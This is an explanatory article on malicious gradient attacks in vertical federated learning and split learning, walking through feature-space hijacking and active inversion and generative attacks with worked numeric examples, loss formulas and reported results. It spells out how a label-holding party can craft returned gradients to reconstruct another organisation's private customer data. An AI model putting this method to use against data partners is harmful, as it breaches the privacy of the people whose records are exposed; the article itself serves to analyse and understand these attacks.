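# Malicious gradient attacks in vertical federated learning

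## Why does one party control what the others learn?

Vertical federated learning (VFL) lets several organisations train one machine-learning model about the same people when each organisation holds different information about them and none wants to hand over its data. Take a bank and an insurer with the same customers. The bank has balances, spending and loan repayments. The insurer has ages, policies and past claims, and it wants to predict who will file a claim next year. Spending habits would probably improve the prediction, but the bank cannot or will not send them. Under VFL, the bank runs its data through its own neural network and sends the insurer only the output, a list of numbers for each customer. The insurer feeds those numbers, together with its own, into another network that makes the prediction.

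Researchers call the insurer the active party because it holds the labels (here, who claimed and who did not) and runs the training. The bank is a passive party, which has features (the input data) but no labels. A system can have several passive parties. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer that uses data from a maker of wearable devices and a healthcare centre to judge underwriting risk. *HybridFL* (2026), a paper on detecting financial crime, mentions the same pattern in finance.

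Federated learning is "vertical" when the parties own different columns of a table with one row per customer. In horizontal federated learning they own different rows, as when two banks keep the same kind of records on different people. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) explains that horizontal participants exchange model parameters and each end up with a copy of the whole model, while a vertical participant keeps its own piece, exchanges intermediate results, and can predict nothing without the others. This difference matters for security because a party with the whole model can test it alone.

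It is unclear how widely VFL is used in practice. Liu and colleagues reported strong growth in commercial projects and gave the example of WeBank, a Chinese online bank that built risk models with an invoice agency. Three years later, Wu, Qin and colleagues wrote in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) that very few systems had reached real use. They also compared pairs of databases from a corpus extracted from Wikidata and found that the records matched in full in only 0.2% of the potential VFL pairs. Those databases are not customer files, and two firms that both store phone numbers would match more of their records, but the one-to-one matching in the bank and insurer example is still a favourable case. Some of the industrial systems listed in *Tree-based Models for Vertical Federated Learning* (2025), including those at ByteDance and Tencent, use decision trees. A decision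 tree has no weights for a returned gradient to adjust, so the attack described here applies to the neural-network form of VFL.

### One training round

Before training, the active party sets the task, recruits the other parties, and agrees with them on incentives and network designs. Zhao and colleagues stress that it does not have to disclose the task, so the bank may not know that the model predicts claims, or even how many classes there are. The parties then find their common customers, usually by private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that identifies shared customers without revealing the others. From then on, both sides process the same customers in the same order. Yu, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* that, as a side effect, an insider can match each exchanged output to the exact record behind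 it.

Each round takes a batch of n customers. For customer i, the bank feeds its private features xᵢ into its bottom model f, whose adjustable weights are θ, and gets an embedding:

hᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ)

It sends hᵢ to the insurer. The insurer computes an embedding uᵢ from its own features with its own bottom model, joins the two, and passes them to the top model F, with weights ψ, which predicts ŷᵢ = F(uᵢ, hᵢ; ψ). The insurer then compares the predictions with the true labels yᵢ. The result is the loss, a single number that grows as the predictions get worse:

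L = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the penalty for one prediction. The insurer adjusts its own weights to lower L. It cannot adjust the bank's, because it has neither xᵢ nor θ. So it computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each embedding, gᵢ = ∂L/∂hᵢ, and sends that back. For every number in the embedding, this returned gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if the number rose a little. The bank finishes the job with the chain rule,

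∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ gᵢ · ∂hᵢ/∂θ

and moves its weights a small step against the result, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step:

θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

Liu and colleagues give this as the general procedure for neural-network VFL. The parties repeat it until the model stops improving. After training, prediction still requires every party. The insurer names a customer, and the bank computes that customer's embedding and sends it to the insurer. The insurer therefore keeps receiving embeddings for as long as the service runs, including those of customers who were never in the training set.

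### The bank cannot see the loss

In the chain rule, the bank computes ∂hᵢ/∂θ from its own data and weights but takes the other factor, gᵢ, on trust. The loss enters the bank's calculation only through gᵢ, so if the insurer returns ∂M/∂hᵢ for some other loss M, the bank runs gradient descent on M with the same code as before. *Active Gradient Manipulation for Privacy Breaching in Vertical Federated Learning* (Jeter, Vu and colleagues, 2025) writes out this chain rule with an attacker's loss in place of the agreed one. The insurer doesn't need to know θ or the design of f, because it differentiates only with respect to the embedding the bank has just sent.

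A bottom model with a single weight illustrates this. Let h = wx, with one customer whose private feature is x = 2, a starting weight w = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. The bank sends h = 1. The attacker wants the embedding to be 3, so it chooses the loss M = ½(h − 3)², whose derivative with respect to h is h − 3, and returns g = −2. The bank knows x, so it multiplies g by ∂h/∂w = x = 2 and gets a weight gradient of −4. Its new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9. The next time the bank computes this customer's embedding, the result is 1.8.

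| Round | Embedding h | Returned gradient g = h − 3 | Weight gradient g · x | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.8 | −1.2 | −2.4 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 2.28 | −0.72 | −1.44 | 1.284 |

Each update multiplies the output's distance from 3 by 1 − ηx², which here is 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6, so the distance falls from 2 to 1.2 to 0.72. After ten updates it is about 0.012. The attacker has brought the output close to 3 without seeing the network or knowing its input.

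The bank cannot detect the attack from the first message, because an honest insurer could have sent the same number. Suppose the customer did file a claim, and the top model predicts the probability of a claim as σ(4h − 4), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At h = 1 the prediction is 0.5, so the gradient of the usual classification loss is 4 × (0.5 − 1), which is −2 again. More generally, any vector g is the gradient of some loss, such as the product g · h. The bank would need to know the label and the top model to rule out a particular value, and it knows neither. Jeter and colleagues conclude that passive parties have no clear means of telling whether someone has tampered with the gradients.

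The bank also cannot rely on testing the finished model. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) contrasts this with ordinary federated learning, where a participant can measure the accuracy of the model it holds. A server that holds the upper layers can train a legitimate model on the side, from the same embeddings, and present it whenever someone asks for an accuracy test. The bank still has the gradients it received, which may show statistical patterns, but the SplitGuard detector, which is based on such patterns, needs labels that the bank does not hold.

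The attacker chooses only the objective that the victim's network is trained on. The result also depends on what that network can represent and how well its training converges. *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020), which introduced an attack of this kind called feature-space hijacking, states that an adversary can force the victim's network to converge to an arbitrary target function. That claim is too strong for the one-weight model. Suppose there is a second customer with x = 4, and the attacker wants an embedding of 3 from both customers. The first needs w = 1.5 and the second needs w = 0.75. The best compromise in squared error is w = 0.9, which gives embeddings of 1.8 and 3.6. Real bottom models have many more weights and can fit far more.

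### Which embedding should each customer get?

In the example, the attacker wanted an embedding of 3. An attacker that wants private data must be able to work out x from the embedding, which it couldn't do if every customer's embedding were 3. It needs a rule that gives customers with different values of x different embeddings. Suppose it has its own network, a target encoder, that computes 1.5x, and a decoder that divides by 1.5. A customer with x = 2 should then get the embedding 3, and one with x = 4 should get 6. If the bank's model learned that rule, the attacker could use the decoder to recover every customer's feature.

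However, the attacker must know a customer's target to return the right gradient for that customer, and it can't compute 1.5x without x, which is what it is trying to steal. Every attack of this type has to get around this circular dependency.

Jeter and colleagues consider an attacker who already has the full features of a few records in the training set. In their example, a central hospital trains a model with a specialised clinic and also holds the clinic's measurements for some shared patients. For those patients, the attacker can decode the embedding, compare the result with the true measurements, and return the gradient of the error. This trains the clinic's bottom model to produce embeddings that the attacker can decode more accurately, for the other patients as well.

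Without known records, the attacker can only work with the overall distribution of the embeddings. It needs auxiliary data, meaning full records of other people who resemble the victim's customers. Running these records through the target encoder shows how the embeddings should be distributed, including which values are common and which occur together. The attacker can then return gradients that push the bank's embeddings towards the same distribution. Matching distributions is weaker than matching individual records. If x is distributed symmetrically around zero, the bank's encoder could learn −1.5x instead of 1.5x and still produce the same distribution, and the decoder would then return every value with the wrong sign.

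### What kind of attacker this is

Work on privacy in VFL distinguishes two kinds of dishonest participant. An honest-but-curious attacker (Yu and colleagues write "semi-honest") follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious attacker breaks the protocol. Yu and colleagues describe two types of malicious attack. In gradient manipulation, the attacker computes the normal gradients and then alters them. In learning manipulation, it replaces the training goal and sends the resulting crafted gradients. To avoid confusion, Jeter and colleagues distinguish the "active party", which holds the labels, from an "active attack", which is any attack that breaks the protocol, whichever party commits it.

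A malicious insurer is a considerably greater threat to the bank than an honest-but-curious one. An honest-but-curious insurer has to work with the bottom model that honest training produces, which may discard details of a customer's spending that don't help predict claims. A malicious insurer can train the bank's model to keep those details in a form that its own decoder can read. This risks exposure, because its gradients no longer come from the agreed task. Yu and colleagues add that such an attacker typically also has to keep the system's predictions accurate to avoid suspicion.

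Research on tampering with a VFL model's predictions usually treats the passive party as the attacker. *HASSLE* (2025) explains that an active party can change the output trivially, so there is nothing to study. It also notes that a passive party can infer the labels from the gradients returned to it. Here the attacker is the active party, the insurer, which already has the labels and wants the bank's features.

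*URVFL* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the most specific threat model for this setting. The attacker runs the top model and its own bottom model, holds the labels and part of the features, and has an auxiliary dataset of complete, labelled records that does not overlap with the training data. It cannot choose inputs for the victims' bottom models or insert records into their databases. Pasquini and colleagues assume an attacker with less information. It does not know the victim's architecture, weights or even task, and its auxiliary data need no labels but must come from the same domain, such as face images if the victim trains on faces.

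The need for auxiliary data is the hardest part of both assumptions to meet, and Erdoğan and colleagues note that feature-space hijacking cannot start without such data. Yao and colleagues argue that attackers often have samples of the target data, for validation or from public sources. That is easy to accept for photographs, but an insurer would need bank-style spending records for people outside the joint training set, linked to its own kind of data on the same people. The insurer could buy these records or have them from an earlier partnership, but it does not get them by taking part in VFL.

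### Split learning, and who holds the labels

Much of the evidence on crafted gradients comes from split learning, which is related to vertical federated learning but is designed for clients with limited computing power. A client, such as a hospital, keeps the first few layers of a network and leaves the rest to a server. The client sends the server the output of its layers, called "smashed data", and the server sends back a gradient. The server therefore controls what the client's layers learn, just as the insurer controls what the bank's bottom model learns. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of robust ways to verify the integrity of training among the technique's main limitations.

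Yu and colleagues treat neural-network VFL as split learning on data whose columns are divided among the parties. Yao and colleagues instead call split learning a special case of VFL, in which a single passive party owns all the features and the active party has the top model and the labels but no features. The mechanics are the same either way, but the comparison needs care because in split learning the labels usually start out with the client, alongside the data. In the simplest version, the client sends the labels to the server, which computes the loss. In the U-shaped version, the client keeps them and computes the loss itself from the output that the server returns.

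In the U-shaped version of split learning, the client keeps the labels and starts the backward pass, but the gradient still passes through the server's layers before it reaches the client's first layers, so the server can replace it. Because it has the labels, the client does know the task. According to Pasquini and colleagues, split-learning clients choose the architecture before training begins, so they know what the model is for. The bank in a VFL system has no labels and may not know the model's purpose. An attack on split learning therefore works against VFL with little change, but a defence that relies on the client's labels does not.

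### Networks and measures

The attacker relies mainly on two kinds of network, an autoencoder and a discriminator. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns a record into an embedding, and a decoder, which turns the embedding back into a record. Training adjusts both until the output resembles the input. The attacker can train an autoencoder on its auxiliary data without involving the victims, which gives it a target encoder and a decoder that inverts it. A discriminator is a classifier that estimates which of two sources an example came from, in this case the target encoder or the victim's bottom model. The attacker can use the discriminator's errors to measure and reduce the difference between the two sources' distributions.

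Two loss functions recur. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between two lists of numbers. The reconstruction error is the MSE between the victim's true features and the attacker's version of them, and a lower value means the attacker recovered the features more accurately. Its scale depends on the data. For features rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, an attacker who knew nothing about individuals and always guessed the average would have an error of about 1.

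For images, researchers often add two measures for which higher is better. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the mean squared error (MSE) in decibels, relative to the largest possible pixel value, as 10 · log₁₀(peak² / MSE). With pixels between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 decibels, and each tenfold drop in error adds 10. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch, and equals 1 when they are identical. It is sensitive to blurring and lost outlines, which an average over pixels can understate.

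Cosine distance compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their length. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Yao and colleagues use it alongside MSE to measure how closely the victims' embeddings match the target encoder's.

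## How can an attacker impose a representation on data it cannot see?

The feature-space hijacking attack (FSHA) avoids the circular dependency by not using individual targets. The attacker trains a discriminator to recognise the kind of embedding it wants, then returns gradients that make the victim's embeddings harder to distinguish from that kind. Pasquini and colleagues released the attack as a preprint in 2020 and presented it at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in 2021. Shabbir and colleagues still list it among the prominent reconstruction attacks on split learning, the setting it was designed for. Here the insurer can stand in for the server and the bank for the client.

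### The attacker's networks and losses

Under FSHA the insurer puts a discriminator D in the top model's place and adds a target encoder e (Pasquini and colleagues call it the pilot network) and a decoder r. The target encoder takes only the bank's kind of features, and its embeddings have the same length as the bank's. The insurer trains the encoder and decoder together on its auxiliary records x′ by lowering the reconstruction loss:

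L_R = MSE(r(e(x′)), x′)

This loss makes the target encoder keep detail, because if e dropped a customer's spending, r could not restore it and the loss would stay high.

The discriminator outputs the probability that an embedding came from the target encoder. Its loss, averaged over a batch, is

L_D = log(1 − D(e(x′))) + log D(f(x))

The first term falls as D gives the target encoder's embeddings a higher probability, and the second falls as D gives the bank's a lower one. The private features x enter only through f(x), which the bank sends anyway. As printed, the loss has no lower limit, while the usual cross-entropy form, −log D(e(x′)) − log(1 − D(f(x))), pushes D in the same directions but cannot go below zero.

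The third loss is the one the bank unknowingly trains on:

L_f = log(1 − D(f(x)))

The loss L_f falls as D gives the bank's embeddings a higher probability of coming from the target encoder. The insurer differentiates L_f with respect to each embedding h and returns the result, g = ∂L_f/∂h, as the crafted gradient.

In the earlier example of the one-weight bank, suppose most of the target encoder's embeddings lie above 2 and the discriminator has learned D(h) = σ(h − 2). The bank sends h = 1, for which D is about 0.27. The insurer returns the derivative of log(1 − σ(h − 2)), which is −σ(h − 2), or about −0.27. With x = 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the bank's weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.554, and its next embedding for this customer is about 1.11. The insurer did not need a target value for the customer because the slope of the discriminator gave the direction of the update.

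When D rejects an embedding with near certainty, D(h) is close to 0. The same formula then gives a gradient close to 0, so the victim's model barely changes. The logarithmic losses explain how the method works, but Pasquini and colleagues used a Wasserstein loss in their experiments. With this loss, D outputs an unbounded score rather than a probability, and they added a penalty on the discriminator's gradients. They report that this made the attack much more stable and faster to converge.

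The discriminator compares two distributions. Yao and colleagues describe this kind of training as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. At an embedding h, the best possible discriminator outputs p_e(h) / (p_e(h) + p_f(h)), where p_e and p_f are the densities of the target encoder's and the bank's embeddings. Once the densities are equal, the output is ½ everywhere. Its slope is then zero, so the bank receives no further gradient, regardless of which customer has which embedding.

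### Setup and inference

A setup round begins as usual, with the bank sending its embeddings for a batch of customers. The insurer draws a batch of auxiliary records and updates e and r to lower L_R. It then updates D on the two sets of embeddings, uses D to compute the crafted gradients, and sends these to the bank. The bank then runs its normal update.

The insurer trains the target encoder at the same time, so the target for the bank's model keeps changing until the encoder settles. *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) describes a slightly different procedure, in which the attacker trains an autoencoder beforehand. Setup can last as long as the attacker needs because, as Pasquini and colleagues point out, clients depend on the server for the validation error, and a malicious server can report whatever figures keep the training going.

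In the inference phase, the insurer applies its decoder to the embeddings the bank sends:

x̂ = r(f(x))

The decoder has only ever been fitted to outputs of e. It works on outputs of f to the extent that f now behaves like e. Embeddings from the first rounds will not decode well, but training passes over the same customers many times, and the insurer can decode a later embedding of each one. (Swapping the decoder for a classifier turns the attack into one that infers a single attribute.)

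### What the experiments recovered

Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on images. The client's model was a residual network (a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers), and they cut it at four depths. They deliberately made the target encoder shallow and gave it a different design. One setup round is one exchanged batch.

| Private data | Auxiliary data | Setup rounds | Result |
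|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Held-out images from the same dataset | About 1,000 | Accurate reconstructions |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | Held-out images from the same dataset | About 2,000 | Accurate reconstructions |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | Held-out images from the same dataset | About 3,000 | Accurate reconstructions |
| CelebA | UTKFace (faces of people aged 0 to 116) | Not stated | Almost the same error as with CelebA images |
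| TinyImageNet (200 classes of objects) | STL-10 (10 classes) | 2,000 | Recognisable, with altered colours and missing details |
| HAM10000 (10,015 images of skin lesions) | ISIC-2016 (900 images) | 2,000 | Successful reconstructions |
| MNIST | MNIST without one digit | 15,000 | Slightly larger error on the missing digit |

The paper plots its reconstruction errors but does not list the final values. The errors are mean squared errors on pixels scaled from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.04 would correspond to a typical deviation of 0.2, a tenth of the range. Giving the client more of the network's layers slowed the attack but barely changed the final error.

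Omniglot has 1,623 classes with few examples of each, so a decoder memorising some typical images is unlikely to explain the attack's success there. The tests with mismatched auxiliary data also count against memorisation. With CelebA as the auxiliary set and UTKFace as the private one, the attack recovered infants and greyscale pictures, which CelebA lacks. About 190 of TinyImageNet's 200 classes had no counterpart in STL-10. In the MNIST test, Pasquini and colleagues ran ten attacks, each with a different digit missing from the auxiliary data, and only the digit 0 had a clearly larger error. They explain that the attacker can interpolate between the digits it has seen.

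Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, object that earlier attacks, including FSHA, targeted client models that were shallow and too wide for their inputs. A wide model outputs a larger embedding, which carries more of the input. This limits how far the original results generalise, although FSHA still produced good images when Zhu and colleagues ran it against a standard 20-layer network with 15 layers on the client's side. The results are also limited by their use of photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are strongly related and any reader can judge a reconstructed face. A bank's columns have no such layout.

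### The same distribution with the wrong records

None of the attacker's three losses compares a customer's reconstruction with that customer's true record, so they cannot rule out a reversed encoder like the one described earlier. An example with four customers shows the damage. Here x is monthly spending in thousands, the target encoder is still 1.5x, and the decoder still divides by 1.5. The bank's model, however, has learned 7.5 − 1.5x.

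| Customer | Spending x | Target encoder, 1.5x | Bank's model, 7.5 − 1.5x | Decoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 1 |

Both models output 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6, so L_D and L_f are the same for both, and L_R does not involve the bank's data. The insurer would assign D's spending to A and have no sign that anything was wrong. Such errors are worse than guessing the average, which gives an error of about 1 on a scale where returning another customer's value at random gives 2 and returning the value with its sign reversed gives 4.

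The same problem arises in unpaired translation, where a network learns to convert one kind of data into another (photographs into paintings, say) without matching pairs. FSHA has the same mathematical form, with the bank's bottom model translating records into embeddings. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) warned that a large enough network could map its inputs to any permutation of the targets and still match their distribution. It proposed training a second network to restore the original input and penalising the difference. FSHA's attacker cannot do this, because it does not have x to compare with r(f(x)). The remedy is also incomplete. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) notes that an invertible mapping need not preserve the meaning of a specific element, and the bank's model in the table is invertible.

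*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case using measure-preserving automorphisms. A measure-preserving automorphism is a continuous one-to-one rearrangement m of the data that leaves its distribution unchanged. For a normal distribution with mean μ, the mirror m(x) = 2μ − x is an example. If such an m exists, a model that computes e(m(x)) produces the same distribution of embeddings as one that computes e(x), but the decoder returns m(x) instead of x. According to earlier work cited in the paper, such rearrangements exist for all continuous distributions under mild conditions. The paper also shows this happening in practice, with translation methods that turn a handwritten digit into a rotated picture of a different digit.

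Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024), in *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection*, prove a related result for a client with a single linear layer. Write the private data as a matrix X, the weights as W and the embeddings as H = XW. Let U be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the data without changing distances. A client with data XU and starting weights UᵀW sends the same embeddings, because (XU)(UᵀW) = XW. If the server returns any matrix G in place of the honest gradient, the second client's new weights are

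UᵀW − η(XU)ᵀG = Uᵀ(W − ηXᵀG)

This is the first client's update in rotated form, so the two clients' embeddings stay identical in every later round. The server therefore cannot determine whether the data are X or XU, whatever gradients it crafts. The proof covers plain gradient descent, not optimisers such as Adam that rescale each step, and it assumes that the server has no prior knowledge of how X is distributed. FSHA's auxiliary data supply that knowledge. With them, the server can rule out a rotation that would change the data's distribution, as it would for skewed spending figures, but not one that would leave the distribution unchanged.

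Semenov and colleagues also measured how much the error in matching embeddings can differ from the error in the reconstructed records. They ran UnSplit, a passive attack that searches for inputs and weights that reproduce the client's embeddings, against MNIST models. With a dense layer, in which every input affects every output, the attack matched the embeddings to an error of 0.00000003, but the image error was 0.27. With a convolutional client, the embedding error was much higher, at 0.02, but the image error was only 0.05. These results show that a near-perfect match in the embeddings is no evidence of a correct reconstruction, though they do not measure FSHA, because UnSplit uses no auxiliary data.

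### Why the right records often come back

Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They write that the attacker would ideally minimise the distance between f(x) and e(x) for each record, and that L_f is a stand-in for that distance. They say the training promotes a "topological matching" of the two sets of embeddings rather than making the two networks compute the same function. They do not prove that f(x) will match e(x) for each record, but their experiments are good evidence that it usually does for images. The reconstruction error compares each reconstructed image with its own original, so the error would have been large if the attack had mixed up the records.

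Something other than the losses must therefore be selecting the right mapping, but the papers do not isolate it. One plausible but untested explanation is that the networks are simple. There are 24 ways to assign the four embeddings in the table to the four customers, but a model of the form wx + b can produce only two of them, the correct order and its mirror image. Real bottom models are much more flexible, but they tend to give similar records similar embeddings, especially early in training, which makes arbitrary shuffles unlikely. Pasquini and colleagues chose a shallow target encoder for a related reason, to give the client a smooth target that is easier to learn.

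Smoothness does not rule out a mirror-image mapping, but the architecture may help to. A collection of faces looks much the same if every picture is flipped left to right, so a flip is close to a measure-preserving rearrangement. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of the image and keeps the outputs in the same layout. If the client's network and the target encoder both work this way, the client's model cannot easily move the left side of a face to the right. Pasquini and colleagues found that the attack ran significantly faster when the target encoder resembled the client's network, but they did not test whether the resemblance also made the matching more accurate. *Continuous Methods* (2022) offers a similar intuition about image translation, that training favours minimal changes to each sample, but its argument depends on the second, restoring network, which FSHA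 lacks.

The missing-digit test gives some indirect support, because the decoder drew recognisable examples of digits missing from the auxiliary data. If the client's embeddings had matched the target distribution exactly, every missing digit, such as a 7, would have landed where the target encoder places some other digit, and the decoder would have drawn that other digit. The match must therefore have been approximate, and the client's network seems to have extended the target encoder's rule to images of the new digits.

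Semenov and colleagues tested the role of architecture more directly, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. FSHA reconstructed the images when the client used convolutional layers and failed completely when it used dense ones, regardless of the design of the attacker's networks. The attacker's autoencoder was equally accurate on the auxiliary data in both cases. With dense layers, the client's model collapsed, mapping all classes to embeddings that belonged to only a few, so the distributions failed to match and the failure was not a shuffle. The experiment shows that FSHA depends on the client's architecture, but it does not show how often the distributions match well while the records are wrong.

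Dense layers do not always stop the attack. Yao and colleagues ran FSHA on tabular data, using only dense networks and an attacker that held half the features. On a credit dataset, the reconstruction error was about 0.50, half the error from guessing the average. The cosine distance between the target encoder's embeddings and the victims' averaged 0.22 on the credit data and 0.49 on RT_IOT2022, a network traffic dataset. If this measurement compares the two embeddings of the same record, as seems intended, they matched only partly, and less closely on the traffic data.

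A few known records would help the attacker considerably. Shrestha and colleagues prove that one correctly matched pair is enough to identify the true mapping if each input influences only some of the outputs, in a suitable pattern, and the learner searches for the sparsest mapping that fits. The theorem does not apply here because FSHA's attacker does not control how the bank's model depends on x and so cannot impose that search. In the four-customer example, however, knowing A's true spending would immediately expose the mirrored model.

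### The labels play no part

Under FSHA, the gradient for an embedding depends only on the discriminator and the embedding. For example, suppose two customers both have h = 1, but only one filed a claim. With the honest top model from the earlier example, the insurer returns a gradient of −2 for the claimant and +2 for the other customer, but with the discriminator σ(h − 2), it returns −0.27 for both.

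Pasquini and colleagues had good reason to leave the labels out, because their attacker may never receive them. Rebuilding an image does not require its class, and unlabelled auxiliary data are easier to find. The insurer has the labels, so it would waste information by leaving them out.

Suppose that C and D filed claims, A and B did not, and the auxiliary records show the same link between high spending and claims. The mirrored model gives C and D the embeddings 3 and 1.5, which the target encoder gives to people without claims. A discriminator that received both the label and the embedding could detect the mismatch. Only 4 of the 24 assignments keep both groups in place, and the correct one is the only straight line among them. Shrestha and colleagues describe the general principle that a rearrangement is much less likely to survive if it must preserve the distribution within every class.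 Zhu and colleagues already give labels to the discriminators in their passive attack. Yao and colleagues argue that using a discriminator without labels hurts the attacker because the reconstructions are less accurate and the gradients lack the dependence on labels found in honest training.

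## What changes when the attacker holds some of the features?

FSHA uses neither the labels nor the insurer's own features. In VFL, the insurer has these features for every shared customer, and they are often related to the bank's (older customers may spend more, for example). *Active Data Reconstruction Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Vu, Jeter and colleagues, 2023) presents two attacks for this setting. In the Active Inversion Network (AIN), the attacker, like the central hospital in the earlier example, already knows the full records of some customers in the training set. In the Active Generative Network (AGN), it knows no such records and relies on the distribution of full records in the population. Jeter and colleagues later extended both attacks from one passive party to several.

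In *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN training in Vertical Federated Learning*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved that when the passive party's bottom model is a single linear layer, an active party that knows nothing about the private features cannot reconstruct them, even by returning arbitrary gradients. Their proof uses the rotation argument that Semenov and colleagues later applied to split learning.

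### AIN: regression on known records

Under AIN, the insurer replaces the top model with a decoder r, which takes both parties' embeddings and outputs a full record. Let aᵢ be the insurer's own features for customer i, and let K be the customers in the current batch whose bank features it already knows. The loss is the squared error on those customers:

L_AIN = (1/|K|) Σ_{i∈K} ‖r(uᵢ, hᵢ) − (aᵢ, xᵢ)‖²

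In each training step, the bank sends its embeddings for the whole batch. The insurer picks out the customers in K, decodes their embeddings and computes the loss. It updates the decoder and its own bottom model to lower L_AIN, then returns ∂L_AIN/∂hᵢ to the bank, which runs its normal update. After training, the insurer applies the decoder to every customer's embedding.

In the one-weight bank example, the insurer can use a known customer to help expose an unknown one. Suppose the decoder stays fixed at h/1.5 and the insurer knows that the first customer has x = 2. At w = 0.5 the bank sends h = 1, which decodes to 0.67. The derivative of the squared error with respect to h is 2 × (0.67 − 2)/1.5, or about −1.78. The bank multiplies this by x = 2 and, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises its weight to about 0.856. A second customer has x = 4, which the insurer does not know. The update moves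 that customer's decoded value from 1.33 to 2.28. If the insurer continues, w approaches 1.5 and both customers' embeddings decode correctly.

Known records can also remove the rotation problem, because any rotation that fits them must leave each one unchanged. If the insurer knows as many records as the bank has features, and none of them is a weighted sum of the others, the only rotation that fits is the one that changes nothing. This guarantee does not hold for a deeper bottom model, and the two networks may memorise the known customers.

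In AIN, customers outside K do not appear in the loss, so their returned gradients are exactly zero. If the insurer knew 1,000 of 50,000 customers, a batch of 100 would contain two known customers on average, and the bank would receive about 98 zero vectors. The papers do not discuss this pattern, which honest training would hardly ever produce. Jeter and colleagues give no training-set size for their AIN experiments, so it is unclear how many known records each batch contained.

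### AGN: a discriminator for whole records

Without known records, the insurer has no xᵢ to subtract from the decoder's output, so it cannot compute a squared error. AGN falls back on a discriminator, as FSHA does, but this discriminator judges complete records instead of embeddings. A generator G turns the two parties' embeddings into a full record, and the insurer overwrites its own part of that record with the true values aᵢ. Call the remaining part, the guess at the bank's features, x̃ᵢ. The discriminator D learns to distinguish these half-invented records from real ones (a′, x′) drawn from the population:

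L_D = −(1/n) Σᵢ log D(a′ᵢ, x′ᵢ) − (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 − D(aᵢ, x̃ᵢ))

The generator's loss falls when the discriminator accepts its records as real:

L_G = −(1/n) Σᵢ log D(aᵢ, x̃ᵢ)

Both papers omit the minus signs that the logarithms need for gradient descent. In each step, the insurer draws a batch of real records, generates a record for every customer in the training batch, and updates D to lower L_D. It then updates G to lower L_G and returns ∂L_G/∂hᵢ to the bank. The bank now receives a gradient for every customer, because every generated record enters the loss.

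Unlike under FSHA, the gradient also depends on the insurer's own features. Suppose two customers both have h = 1, which the generator decodes to spending of 0.67. The trained discriminator accepts a spending figure s with probability σ(s − 1) for a 25-year-old and σ(s − 3) for a 60-year-old. The returned gradients are about −0.39 and −0.61, so they push the bank's model more strongly towards a higher figure for the older customer.

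Holding some of the features lets the attacker rule out some of the errors that FSHA allows. If spending rises with age, a mirrored model would give the oldest customers the lowest spending, and the discriminator could learn to reject that combination. However, it cannot detect a swap of spending figures between two 40-year-olds, since both records remain plausible. The generator could even ignore the bank's embeddings where the attacker's own features are informative enough. Vu and colleagues argue that a generated record is more likely to match the true one when the attacker knows more of it, which is a reasonable intuition but not a proof.

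The attacker may also struggle to spot its mistakes. *No More Guessing* (2026), which studies attacks on horizontal federated learning, points out that wrong reconstructions are much harder to recognise in tables than in images. AGN makes this worse because it trains the generator to make its errors look plausible.

Vu and colleagues say AGN needs no auxiliary data, but they use "auxiliary data" to mean known training records. The discriminator still needs a large supply of complete records from the same population. The insurer also has the labels. Both papers mention that it could use them, but the implementation does not.

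### Images

In the image tests, each party held half of every picture. The attacker had the lower half and tried to reconstruct the upper half of test-set images. Vu and colleagues used MNIST and USCensus, a table of census records. Jeter and colleagues added CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The two attacks used different setups.

| Data | Records known to AIN | Bottom model facing AIN | Training records for AGN | Bottom model facing AGN | Result |
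|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 to 3,000 | 2 dense layers | 50,000 | 2 dense layers | AIN can beat AGN with 1,000 known images |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 to 2,000 | 3-layer convolutional network | 50,000 | 1 dense layer | AGN beats AIN |
| USCensus | 50 to 3,000 | 3 dense layers | 100,000 | 1 dense layer | AGN reaches about 99% accuracy; AIN needs about 3,000 known records to match it |

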